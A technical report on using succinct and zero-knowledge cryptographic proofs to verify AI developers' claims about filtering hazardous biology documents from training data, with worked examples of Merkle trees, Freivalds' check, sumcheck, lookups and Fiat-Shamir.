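# Succinct Proofs and Zero Knowledge in Verifying Training-Data Filtering

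## The claim to be checked and the two properties of a proof

Training-data filtering removes selected documents from the text that a language model learns from. AI developers use it to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model, such as what makes a virus more transmissible. Outsiders who want to rely on this filtering have difficulty checking it, because one company usually holds the documents, the filtering program and the model, and has commercial and safety reasons not to show them. Cryptography can partly solve this problem with proofs that a computation ran as stated. Such a proof can spare the outsider from repeating the computation, and it can keep the underlying data secret. These are separate properties, though people often treat them as one. Each adds its own overhead, and which one matters depends on who is checking.

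The developer, called the prover in cryptography, is the company that filtered the data, trained the model and now has to convince someone else that it did so. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, whether a regulator, a hired auditor, a rival state, a customer or the public. The word "auditor" is best kept for a verifier who may see the data or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) under a duty of confidentiality. The raw corpus is the set of documents before filtering, and the retained corpus is the set left afterward.

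### One filter in detail

Few developers have published a filter in full. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) publishes one for a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters, all trained from scratch, some with text on dual-use biology and some without. The raw corpus for pretraining, the long first phase of training, held 409,935,485 web documents, or about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

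The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which the team had a language model extract from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. A simple program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the corpus with no further review. The rest go to the second stage, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned to recognise hazardous biology. It scores each document in chunks, and if any chunk scores above a set threshold, the filter removes the document.

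What O'Brien and colleagues call the strong filter skips the second stage, the classifier, and removes every document that the blocklist catches. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or roughly 34.5 million. The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would otherwise remove, and how many it keeps depends heavily on its threshold. At a threshold of 0.0105, the two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the annealing set, a smaller and more specialised collection for the last phase of training. At 0.5, it removed 2.02%. "The filter" therefore has to mean one program with a fixed word list, classifier weights and threshold. Otherwise, a developer could adjust the threshold afterwards and truthfully make the same claim about quite different corpora.

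The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. A regulator might therefore want to give a developer credit for such a filter. But O'Brien and colleagues also observed that the frontier developers who had mentioned filtering their pretraining data did not say precisely what they had filtered, how, or how much.

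### Two statements in one claim

A developer who announces "we removed the hazardous documents before training" is making a claim with two parts:

1. The filter marks every document in the retained corpus "keep".
2. The developer trained the model only on the retained corpus.

Statement 1 concerns only the retained corpus, so it would still be true if the developer removed more documents than the filter required. A verifier therefore does not need the raw corpus, which is useful because the raw corpus contains the hazardous material.

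Statement 2 must cover every phase of training, or hazardous text could enter in a later one. This is one reason O'Brien and colleagues filtered their annealing set separately. The word "only" allows documents to be repeated. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were trained on some documents more than once to match the unfiltered model's total of 550 billion tokens.

Each statement is of little use without the other. A developer who proved only the first could show the verifier a clean corpus and train on something else. If the developer proved only the second, the verifier would know that the model was trained on a particular corpus, but not what that corpus contained.

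Existing proof systems do not all address this claim, even when their descriptions sound alike. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) bears on the second statement. In its design, a developer proves that each update in a fine-tuning run used admissible samples from a fixed dataset, and the proof fails if the developer swaps in an inadmissible sample or skips an update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies an outcome of training. The developer fixes a model, the verifier then picks test sequences, and the developer proves what the model scored on them. A low score on questions about biological weapons would establish neither of the statements above, because a model can do badly on a test for many reasons.

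A proof takes the filter as given, so neither statement establishes that the filter is any good. A program that marks every document "keep" would satisfy both. The Deep Ignorance blocklist, whose terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", caught 98.21% of the hazardous documents in a test set that included ordinary web documents, but only 44.02% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It takes people who understand the biology to judge whether such a filter is acceptable, and they can do so only by examining or testing it.

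### Fixing the corpus with a commitment

Before anyone can prove anything about a corpus, both sides must know which corpus is meant, and the developer must be unable to change it. A commitment meets both requirements by fixing a large body of data with a short fingerprint. It is usually built from a hash function, a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 32 bytes, so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

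Take a retained corpus of four documents, d₁ to d₄, and write H for the hash function. The developer proceeds in three steps:

- hash each document: h₁ = H(d₁), and so on up to h₄;
- hash the results in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄);
- hash the pair that is left into a single root: H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

The developer sends the verifier only the root. If the developer later changes a comma in d₃, then h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄ and the root. To show that d₃ was in the original corpus, the developer sends d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier recomputes h₃, h₃₄ and the root, and compares the result with the root it already has. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. It is useful because, as ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) explains, the prover can open the commitment at one place by revealing the hashes along a single path. The length of the path grows only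 with the logarithm of the number of documents. For a billion documents it has 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) requires a commitment to be binding, so that the prover cannot change the content, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content. The tree above is binding but not hiding, because anyone who sees h₃ can test a guess at d₃ by hashing the guess. A hiding commitment mixes a secret random string into each document before hashing it, so that no one can test a guess without knowing the string.

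The prover and verifier both know the root, the filter and the claimed result. ZKProof (2022), a community effort to standardise the field, calls this shared information the instance and the prover's private input the witness. For statement 1, the witness is the text of the retained documents, plus the classifier's weights if the developer keeps those secret. It also includes every intermediate value of the computation because, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes, the prover must show that the values of all intermediate variables are consistent at every step.

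### Soundness, succinctness and zero knowledge

A proof is useless without soundness, which means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with negligible probability. eth-act's *zkEVM Interface*, a chapter of documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, defines soundness as a game. A cheating prover sees the system's public parameters and then chooses a program, an input, a false output and a purported proof. The system is sound if every cheater with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of getting such a proof accepted. (Strictly speaking, a system whose guarantee holds only against realistic computing power is an "argument", and "proof" is reserved for the stronger case. ZKProof uses "proof" for both, as most people do.) The companion property, completeness, means that an honest developer with a true claim can always convince the verifier.

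A commitment's root is only 32 bytes long and the number of possible corpora is unlimited, so almost any root is the root of some harmless corpus, even if nobody could ever find it. Proving only that such a corpus exists would therefore be meaningless. The developer has to prove *knowledge* of documents that have this root and pass the filter. ZKProof makes the same distinction for a single hashed value, and this is why the proof systems discussed here are mostly proofs of knowledge.

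A succinct proof is short, and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. The saving comes from random checks on an encoded record of the computation. Definitions of succinctness vary in how much they require. *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*, from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, reports that some writers insist on proofs of constant size, while many accept proofs that grow with a power of the logarithm of the computation's size. It argues for a looser test, under which a proof is succinct if it beats the trivial method of sending the verifier the whole witness to check directly. That test is sensible for data filtering, where the developer could actually send the documents and let the verifier run the filter.

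Zero knowledge protects the developer, because the proof reveals nothing about the witness except that the claim is true. Formally, anyone could produce a convincing imitation of everything the verifier sees without having the witness, so the verifier cannot learn anything else about the witness from it. Liang and colleagues require soundness to hold against a developer who will cheat in any way available, and zero knowledge to hold against a verifier who follows the rules but tries to recover weights or data from the messages. Zero knowledge does not hide the instance, so the verifier learns the blocklist or the number of documents if the instance includes them.

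eth-act describes succinctness and zero knowledge as orthogonal, and recent theory bears this out. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, construct a proof for calculations with rounded numbers, the kind that real computers perform. The verifier reads the input and does little more, however large the calculation, and nothing in the protocol hides anything. Zero knowledge arrives as a separate extension. It needs an extra assumption, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and the messages grow nearly in proportion to the length of the witness. With a corpus for a witness, that would be a great deal of communication.

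### The four combinations

Since a sound method of checking can have or lack each property, there are four cases, and working examples exist of all of them.

zkLLM, a system for proving what a language model computed on a given input, has both properties. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists it with models of up to 13 billion parameters and a proof of under 200 kilobytes, which takes less than 15 minutes to produce for a pass over 2,048 tokens.

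*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) is designed only for succinctness. Its verifier is a client who pays a cloud company to run a neural network and suspects the company of substituting a cheaper one. The client receives a short proof that the answer is correct, but the proof is not designed to keep anything secret from the client.

The system of Shamsabadi and colleagues is an example of zero knowledge without succinctness. A developer proves to one verifier that a training run added the right amount of random noise to protect individual records, without disclosing the data or the model. The developer and verifier exchange messages during the proof. A run on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, took about 100 hours. *Do You Need a Zero Knowledge Proof?* (Ernstberger, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2024) notes that communication in this family of protocols grows in proportion to the number of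 multiplications in the computation. The commitments also depend on a key that only the participating verifier holds, so a second verifier would have to repeat the procedure.

In the last case, inspection, the developer shows an auditor the documents and the auditor runs the filter. Inspection uses no cryptographic proof, though it may use a commitment to establish that these are the right documents. Confidentiality depends on contracts and physical security.

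| | Zero knowledge | No zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | zkLLM: a proof of under 200 kB that a language model gave a certain output, with the weights kept secret | SafetyNets, by Ghodsi and colleagues: a short proof for a cloud customer, with no attempt at secrecy |
| Not succinct | Confidential-DPproof, by Shamsabadi and colleagues: a long exchange with one verifier, who sees neither data nor model | Inspection: an auditor receives the documents and runs the filter again |

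The usual terms make the top right-hand cell easy to overlook, so this report calls a proof of that kind a plain succinct proof, meaning one that is sound and succinct but not zero-knowledge.

### How "ZK" came to mean "short"

Much of the software in that cell has "ZK", short for "zero knowledge", in its name. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the term in 1985 with an exact meaning that concerns secrecy. The looser use began with cryptocurrencies. The first large deployment of succinct proofs was Zcash, a currency that conceals the details of payments. It needed proofs that were both short and secret, so "zero-knowledge proof" described them correctly. a16z crypto suggests that the label may have stuck from there, partly because there was no handy word for a succinct proof.

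Buterin's *On-chain scaling to potentially ~500 tx/sec through mass tx validation* (2018), a forum post by a founder of Ethereum, is an early example of the zero-knowledge label being applied to a scheme that did not keep its data secret. Buterin proposed that an intermediary collect many transactions and publish one "ZK-SNARK" showing that all of them were valid, so that the network would not have to check each one. (SNARK stands for succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, and "non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message.) The transactions would go onto the public blockchain, compressed but readable by anyone. O'Leary (2018), in *‘500 Transactions a Second’*, reported the plan as a new use for a technique that Zcash had pioneered, though the plan used the technique for compression and not secrecy.

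The habit has since spread to general tools. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, can prove that almost any program ran correctly, so it is an obvious candidate for proving that a filter ran. Yet most zkVMs are not zero knowledge unless the user adds a computationally heavy extra layer, according to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*. Earlier versions of the firm's own zkVM, Jolt, were not zero knowledge either, because some of the prover's messages leaked data about the witness. *zkMIPS*, a post on the security of another zkVM, calls this newer use of "zero knowledge" an abuse of terminology. The usage persists in *SoK*, a survey of the field by Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), which introduces zkVMs by their succinct proofs of correct execution.

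Confusing succinctness with zero knowledge has practical consequences. In July 2024, RISC Zero (2024) issued a security notice about its zkVM, which it had designed from the start to offer zero knowledge. Outside researchers had found that several systems of the same type, including RISC Zero's, could not be proved to have that property. The company knew of no attack, rated the severity as low, and said that the vast majority of applications depend mainly on correctness and succinctness. That is reassuring for a blockchain with public transactions, but a developer who had used the zkVM on a confidential corpus would be among the minority the company cautioned. The reverse mistake is less dangerous. A regulator who writes "ZK proof" into a rule when quick checking would be enough asks the developer to build unnecessary secrecy.

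### A running example

The following round numbers illustrate the scale and do not describe an actual developer. Suppose the retained corpus holds 1 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10¹² tokens in all. The filter is a classifier with 400 million parameters, about the size of ModernBERT-Large, and it reads every document. Running such a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes about 6, the same rules of thumb that O'Brien and colleagues start from. The developer then trains a model with 70 billion parameters on the same tokens, using GPUs that each sustain 4×10¹⁴ operations a second.

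| Computation | Calculation | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | 2 × (4×10⁸) × 10¹² | 8×10²⁰ | about 560 |
| Training the model | 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × 10¹² | 4.2×10²³ | about 290,000 |

In this example, training takes about 500 times as much computation as filtering. Having the classifier read every document adds to the filtering work. In the Deep Ignorance pipeline, a blocklist cleared more than nine in ten documents before the classifier ran. Even so, the example probably understates the work of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and applying their filter took the equivalent of 0.83% of the operations in a training run, but the filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half. That is about 2,900 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 for training one model. Real filtering jobs spend time on string searches and other work that a count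 of GPU operations leaves out, so 560 GPU-hours is better read as a lower bound.

These figures are for the computation without any cryptographic proof. A verifier who checks by re-execution, meaning by running the computation again, would need the same resources. To check statement 1, the verifier would have to receive about 4 terabytes of text, at four bytes a token, and run 80 GPUs for seven hours. Repeating the training run would take the same 80 GPUs about five months.

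## How a succinct proof spares the verifier the work

Repeating the filtering in the running example would take a verifier at least 560 GPU-hours. A succinct proof replaces most of that work with random checks, in which the verifier tests a large calculation at a point the developer could not predict. The simplest example, which Freivalds published in 1977, checks the multiplication of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a neural network such as the classifier.

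### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose the developer multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. In a classifier, A could hold weights and B the numbers that represent n tokens of text, one column per token. Computing C the usual way takes n³ multiplications. To check C, the verifier picks a random number r, forms the column x = (1, r, r², ..., rⁿ⁻¹), and computes Cx and A(Bx). If C is the true product, the two results agree for every r. The check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each time takes n² multiplications.

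For n = 4,096, that makes about 5×10⁷ multiplications instead of 7×10¹⁰, or roughly 1,400 times fewer.

A small example shows why one random number is enough. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the developer reports a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = 10, x is (1, 10), and the verifier gets A(Bx) = (239, 543) and Cx = (239, 553). The results differ, so the verifier rejects C, as it would for any r except 0.

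In general, multiplying a wrong row's errors by x gives a nonzero polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1, which is zero for at most n − 1 values of r. The arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a prime p, so r can take p values. These remainders form a finite field, meaning that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide them much like ordinary fractions. In the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) therefore bounds the chance of accepting a false product by (n − 1)/p. With p near 2³¹ and n = 4,096, a false product passes at most about once in 520,000 tries. A second check with a fresh r squares that chance.

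The saving depends on having many columns. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that for a single column, preparing the check takes as much work as the multiplication itself. They get around this by encoding a public weight matrix in advance. A laptop can then check an untrusted server's matrix products and run the model's remaining steps itself, while the server does almost no extra work.

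Freivalds' check also requires the verifier to hold the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights cannot run it. Even with full access, the verifier would have to read every matrix that passes between the classifier's layers. Over a whole corpus, these matrices take up far more space than the documents. To save more work, the verifier needs a check that does not involve reading them.

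### The sumcheck protocol

In 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a very long list of numbers while the verifier adds up almost none of them. It suits neural networks because they multiply matrices, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum.

The list 0, 1, 2, 4 has a total of 7, and its entries can be labeled, in order, with the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals each entry at its label. It also has values at other points, such as (3, 5), and the protocol relies on those values.

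1. The prover claims that the total is 7.
2. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up over x₂, and sends the result: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 + 6 = 7, and continues.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and sends it. Since 5×3 + 1 = 16, the prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 16.
4. The prover sends g(3, X) = 4X + 6. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 6 + 10 = 16, as required.
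5. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and computes 4×5 + 6 = 26. It then works out g(3, 5) = 6 + 5 + 15 = 26 for itself. The two agree, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 12. The honest message 5X + 1 would fail the verifier's check, so the prover has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 10X + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, and these cross at X = 0. When the verifier picks 3, the false line gives 31 where the true one gives 16, and the prover has to defend a new false claim. It might send 19X + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 31. The verifier picks 5 and gets 101, but g(3, 5) is 26, so it rejects the claim. The prover escapes detection only if a random number lands on a crossing point in one of the two rounds, which happens with probability at most 2/p.

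For a polynomial with v variables and degree at most d in each, Thaler gives the bound vd/p. A list of 2⁴⁰ numbers, about one for each token in the running example, needs 40 rounds. If the prover sends three field elements of 16 bytes in each round, its messages total about two kilobytes. The prover does only a constant factor more work than adding up the list requires. The verifier's one remaining heavy computation is evaluating g at the final random point.

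### Turning the filter's run into equations

A filter does more than add up lists, so the developer first has to express the filter's computation in a form that sumcheck can handle. ZKProof describes the standard method, which assigns a variable to every value in the computation and an equation to every step. If a step multiplies y₁ by y₂ to give y₃, its equation is y₃ − y₁y₂ = 0.

Proving that a score does not exceed a threshold takes a little more work. Suppose the classifier gives a document a score of 37 and the threshold is 50. The prover writes the difference, 13, in binary as 8 + 4 + 1. Each binary digit b must satisfy the equation b(1 − b) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do. A score of 60 would make the difference −10. In a finite field with p elements, −10 is the same as p − 10, which is too large to write in a few binary digits, so no choice of digits would satisfy the equations.

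For statement 1, the equations describe the classifier's run on every retained document and require it to mark each one "keep". The verifier checks the equations together by drawing random weights, and the prover shows by sumcheck that the weighted sum of all the left-hand sides is zero. If any equation fails and each equation has an independent random weight, the sum is zero with probability only 1/p.

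One hazardous document in a billion is therefore as likely to make the proof fail as a million of them. By contrast, an auditor who spot-checks the filter by re-running it on 1,000 random documents has a one-in-a-million chance of finding that one document.

The equations have to describe exact whole-number arithmetic, but AI models normally run on rounded numbers, and the rounding can change with the hardware and the order of additions. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a plain succinct proof system for language models, therefore defines a whole-number version of the model and proves that version's output. The conversion loses some accuracy. On a standard text set, the most likely next word according to the whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A converted filter would likewise mark some borderline documents differently, so the developer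 must filter with the converted version and name it in the claim.

Finite fields also create a risk that an equation holds for remainders modulo p but fails for the actual numbers, which would let a prover alter the computation and still pass. Solberg's prime is just under 2³¹, and a single entry of a matrix product can reach 2²⁹, so the system has to prove for every step that neither side of the equation can wrap around.

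### Polynomial commitments

At the end of the sumcheck example, the verifier needed g(3, 5). To compute it from the list 0, 1, 2, 4, the verifier would have to read the whole list, and in a proof about a filter the list is the witness. Sumcheck alone therefore does not give a succinct proof about a large witness (ZKProof, 2020).

A polynomial commitment lets the verifier check the final value without seeing the list. The prover commits to the list before the first round. At the end, it sends the value 26 and a short proof that the committed polynomial takes this value at (3, 5). The prover has to commit first because, if it could choose the list after learning the random points, it could choose one that passes the final check.

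A Merkle tree commits the prover to one string of values but, as Thaler points out, does not show that they come from a single polynomial of low degree. Many systems therefore lengthen the data with an error-correcting code before hashing it. Thaler gives the example of the lists (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0) modulo 11. Used as coefficients, they give the polynomials 2 + x + x² and 2 + x, and each list is encoded as its polynomial's values at all 11 points. The lists differ in one place out of three, but their encodings differ in ten places out of eleven. Since even a small change to the data changes almost the whole encoding, the verifier can open the tree at relatively few random places and test whether the values there are consistent. Solberg's system commits to the weights and every intermediate value this way, using a code that doubles the length of the data.

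### Lookups for non-linear steps

Neural networks also apply functions such as exponentials and square roots, which take many equations to write out. It takes less work to list all valid input-output pairs in a table that both sides know, and to prove that every pair used in the run appears there. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that the work grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table.

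The method in Solberg's system, called LogUp, turns this into a comparison of two sums. Suppose the table holds 2, 3 and 5, and the run looks up 2, 2 and 5. The prover states how often the run used each row, and the verifier picks a random X. Then

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) = 2/(X − 2) + 0/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 5).

If the run had used 4, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X − 4), so the two sides could be equal at only a few values of X. The prover can use further rounds of sumcheck to show that the sums agree. In a real table, each row is a pair, which the protocol first merges into one number.

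Working modulo p causes a problem here too, because p copies of 1/(X − 4) add up to zero. A prover could therefore hide an invalid value by using it p times. One pass over 16,384 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 7×10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller than p.

### The Fiat–Shamir step

So far the verifier has had to take part in every round, which limits who can rely on the result. If a regulator shows a colleague the record of such an exchange, it proves little, as Thaler explains, because the regulator and the prover could have agreed on the "random" numbers beforehand.

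The Fiat–Shamir step removes the verifier from the exchange. The prover computes each random number by hashing everything it has sent so far, and anyone can later repeat the hashing and check the result. The hash must include the message that the number is meant to test, so that the prover can't know the number before choosing the message. In the example above, a prover who claimed a total of 12 and knew in advance that the first number would be 3 could send 4X + 4. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, and its value at 3 is the correct 16. The prover could answer honestly from there on, and the verifier would accept.

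The statement must also go into the hash. For a filter, the statement includes the root of the corpus and the exact filter. If the hash left out the root, a dishonest developer could obtain the random numbers first and then look for a convenient corpus. Thaler reports that several widely used systems had an error of this kind. To prevent this, *VRMaaS* (2026), a proof system for the models that score answers during AI training, hashes the full public statement and all earlier messages.

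Removing the verifier also lets a dishonest prover make failed attempts in private. In a live exchange, a system that accepts a false claim once in 2⁶⁰ attempts may be safe enough, because the verifier would notice the failures long before then. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can try different messages unseen until the hash produces a number that lets the false claim pass. Thaler cites an estimate that nearly 2⁶⁴ evaluations of one older hash function cost $45,000 in 2020, and notes the usual advice that cheating should take about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps of work. Solberg's proof has an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, partly because the prover must do about a billion hash evaluations for each attempt at one stage.

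These estimates assume that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real hash function is. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a result by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov about GKR, a protocol that chains sumchecks through the layers of a computation. For any hash function, they can construct a computation for which the non-interactive version of GKR accepts a false statement. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to resemble such a purpose-built computation, but the result gives the verifier a reason to inspect or choose the filter program instead of leaving it entirely to the developer.

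### Which part does what

Soundness depends on all of these parts. The equations and lookups ensure that any wrong step breaks a rule, sumcheck exposes the broken rule, and the commitment stops the prover from changing the data in response to the random numbers. Fiat–Shamir adds no soundness, and a bad implementation of it can destroy soundness.

Two of the parts make the proof succinct. Sumcheck replaces a long sum with a few short messages, and the polynomial commitment replaces the witness with a root and a short opening.

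None of the parts provides privacy. The messages 5X + 1 and 4X + 6 and the final value 26 are calculated from the list, so they reveal some information about it. The commitment has to be binding but doesn't have to be hiding.

A proof that is succinct compared with its witness can still be large compared with the documents. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, while the text is only about 16 kilobytes. A verifier needs 19 seconds on one CPU core to check the proof, whereas re-running the model takes about two seconds, though on a powerful GPU. Covering the running example's 10¹² tokens would take about 240 million separate proofs of this size, or some 35 petabytes for a 4-terabyte corpus. The model in Solberg's tests is 80 times the size of the example's classifier, so proofs about the classifier should be smaller, but a verifier would still need some way to combine them.

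The usual remedy is recursion, in which the prover produces a further proof that it has checked the earlier ones. Since checking a proof is a computation, the prover can repeat this until a single short proof remains. Solberg has cut the verifier's work with recursion in mind, but has built only some components of the recursive layer. A developer who offers a succinct proof of filtering should therefore state its size and checking time for the whole corpus, since figures for one short text are a poor guide to either.

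### Tying the commitment to the real corpus

A valid proof of statement 1 does not show that the committed documents are the ones in the training pipeline. Research on proofs of training usually assumes that they are. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes that the committed dataset is authentic and leaves forged datasets outside its scope.

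Someone therefore has to connect the root to the real corpus, which requires reading every byte once. An auditor could do this by hashing the files as they enter the training system. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 4 terabytes takes a little over an hour, far less work than running the filter. Getting access is harder because the auditor needs to see the files, or at least control the machine that hashes them. Alternatively, the developer could prove statement 2 for the same root, in which case the developer's prover would read the corpus as part of a much larger proof.

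The kind of root also affects how much work the developer and the auditor must do. Thaler gives the example of a hospital that publishes an ordinary hash of its patient records and later proves that it ran a certain analysis on them. The proof has to cover the hashing as well as the analysis, or the hospital could analyse other records. At Solberg's figure of 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, the hashing equations alone would take about two days on one GPU for the 4-terabyte corpus. The developer can avoid this by publishing the proof system's own commitment as the root, but then the auditor has to compute that commitment, including its encoding step, instead of an ordinary hash.

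Succinctness also leaves the developer with all the work of proving. According to Thaler's *Sum-check Is All You Need* (2025), most of that work is committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. Both tasks grow with the number of intermediate values, however short the final proof is. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so the developer takes on much more work than the verifier is spared.

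### When the saving is worth having

Ernstberger and colleagues argue that succinctness is worthwhile only if one verifier has many proofs to check or many verifiers check the same proof. A single verifier with a single claim can use a protocol that has longer messages but requires less work from the prover. They also suggest that simple hash checks or access logs may be enough when the parties already trust each other to a high degree.

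Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a proof that takes 92.5 seconds implies about $2.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, re-running the filter in the running example costs an auditor about $1,400. If proving takes 41 to 50 times as much computing as filtering, a proof reduces total computing only when it replaces more than about 41 to 50 separate re-runs. The true number is probably higher, because checking the proof also takes some computing, and verifiers who all trust one auditor need only one re-run between them.

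This calculation adds the developer's costs to the verifier's, and a regulator might object that only its own budget matters. That objection has some merit when the regulator has no GPUs or must check claims from many developers, but less for one audit of one filter, because the regulator could charge the developer $1,400 and run the filter itself.

Even when there are many verifiers, a succinct proof is not always necessary. Ernstberger and colleagues describe "optimistic" schemes, in which an operator publishes a result along with the data needed to repeat the computation, and challengers can earn money by exposing errors. This can cost less than proving when the data is public, but it does not suit a developer that wants to keep its corpus confidential.

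A succinct proof can also help a single verifier if the work is too expensive to repeat even once. A government agency could afford to repeat the filtering, but it may not be able to afford to repeat the training. Repeating the training run in the example would take 290,000 GPU-hours, or more than $700,000 at the same rate, and a frontier model would need far more. But the developer's proving work also grows with the computation, so the proofs that would save a verifier the most work are also the most expensive to produce.

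## What a succinct proof reveals without zero knowledge

A succinct proof without zero knowledge protects the verifier from a dishonest developer but does little to hide the developer's documents from a curious verifier. How much the verifier can learn from the prover's messages depends on how many proofs it receives, what it already knows and how the developer built the commitment.

### The simulator test

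A proof system is zero knowledge if an efficient program, called a simulator, can take only the public statement and produce messages that nobody can tell apart from a real prover's. Because a verifier could have run the simulator themselves, they gain nothing from the real proof except confidence that the statement is true.

*How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* (Sefranek) defines zero knowledge as a game. An adversary picks a true statement and its witness, receives either a real proof or a simulated one, and guesses which it is. The proof system is zero-knowledge if the adversary is almost equally likely to answer "real" in both cases. The strictest version of the definition requires the two probabilities to be equal, while the weakest requires them only to be close for adversaries with realistic computing power.

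A simulator can produce acceptable proofs without a witness, but this doesn't contradict soundness, because the simulator has an advantage that a real prover lacks. In some systems it has a secret from the setup, and in others it chooses the verifier's random numbers before it writes the messages. The prover who could defend a false total because it knew in advance that the first random number would be 3 had the same advantage.

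The test can expose flaws. PLONK, a succinct proof system that several cryptocurrency projects use, originally had only an informal argument that it was zero knowledge. While trying to write the missing simulator, Sefranek found that some of the commitments lacked the necessary randomness. An attacker who knew two possible witnesses could work out which one the prover had used. PLONK's designers corrected the specification in 2022.

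### What the sumcheck messages give away

The sumcheck example fails the test. The prover claimed that the hidden list 0, 1, 2, 4 added up to 7, and its first message was 5X + 1. This line's values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 6, so the verifier learns that the first two entries add up to 1 and the last two to 6. A simulator that knows only the total could send any line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. There are p such lines and only one fits the list, so anyone who knows the list would almost always recognise the fake.

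The second message, 4X + 6, reveals more. Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 10, so three times the third entry minus twice the first is 6, and three times the fourth minus twice the second is 10. Together, the two messages give three independent equations in four unknowns. If the verifier also knows that the entries are small whole numbers, it can recover the whole list. The first two entries must be 0 and 1 in some order, and the first cannot be 1 because the third would then be 8/3.

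*Making Proofs Zero-Knowledge*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example in which the coefficients of a polynomial of the same form are a loan applicant's salary, social security number and debt. The constant term of the prover's first message is the social security number.

Such small examples overstate how much leaks. For a list of 2⁴⁰ numbers, 40 rounds of three field elements give the verifier at most 120 equations for about a trillion unknowns. But a proof about a neural network runs many sumchecks, and *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes another leak in the GKR protocol. At the end of each layer's sumcheck, the verifier learns the values at two points of a polynomial that encodes the network's intermediate results. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (Chiesa, Forbes and Spooner, 2017) adds that the partial sums in sumcheck messages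 are in general extremely hard to compute, so a verifier may learn something from them that it could not have computed even with a full description of the polynomial.

### What the opened values give away

Hash-based proofs also leak because the prover opens the committed data at random places. For example, the prover encodes the list (2, 1, 1) modulo 11 as the values of 2 + x + x² at 11 points. Opening the point 0 gives 2, which is the first entry. Opening the point 1 gives 4, the sum of the three entries, and opening the point 3 gives 3. Each value gives one equation in the entries, so three of them determine the whole list. A single opening cuts the number of possible lists from 1,331 to 121.

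Practical systems usually avoid test points where the opened value would be a piece of the raw data. *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs* (Haböck and Al Kindi, 2024) reports that many implementations of STARKs, a family of hash-based proofs, do this even when they are not aiming for zero knowledge. The verifier then receives mixtures of the data entries, and each mixture still gives an equation about them. Systems that work in a small field often take some of their test points from a larger field, where each number is made up of several small-field numbers, so a value opened there gives that many equations.

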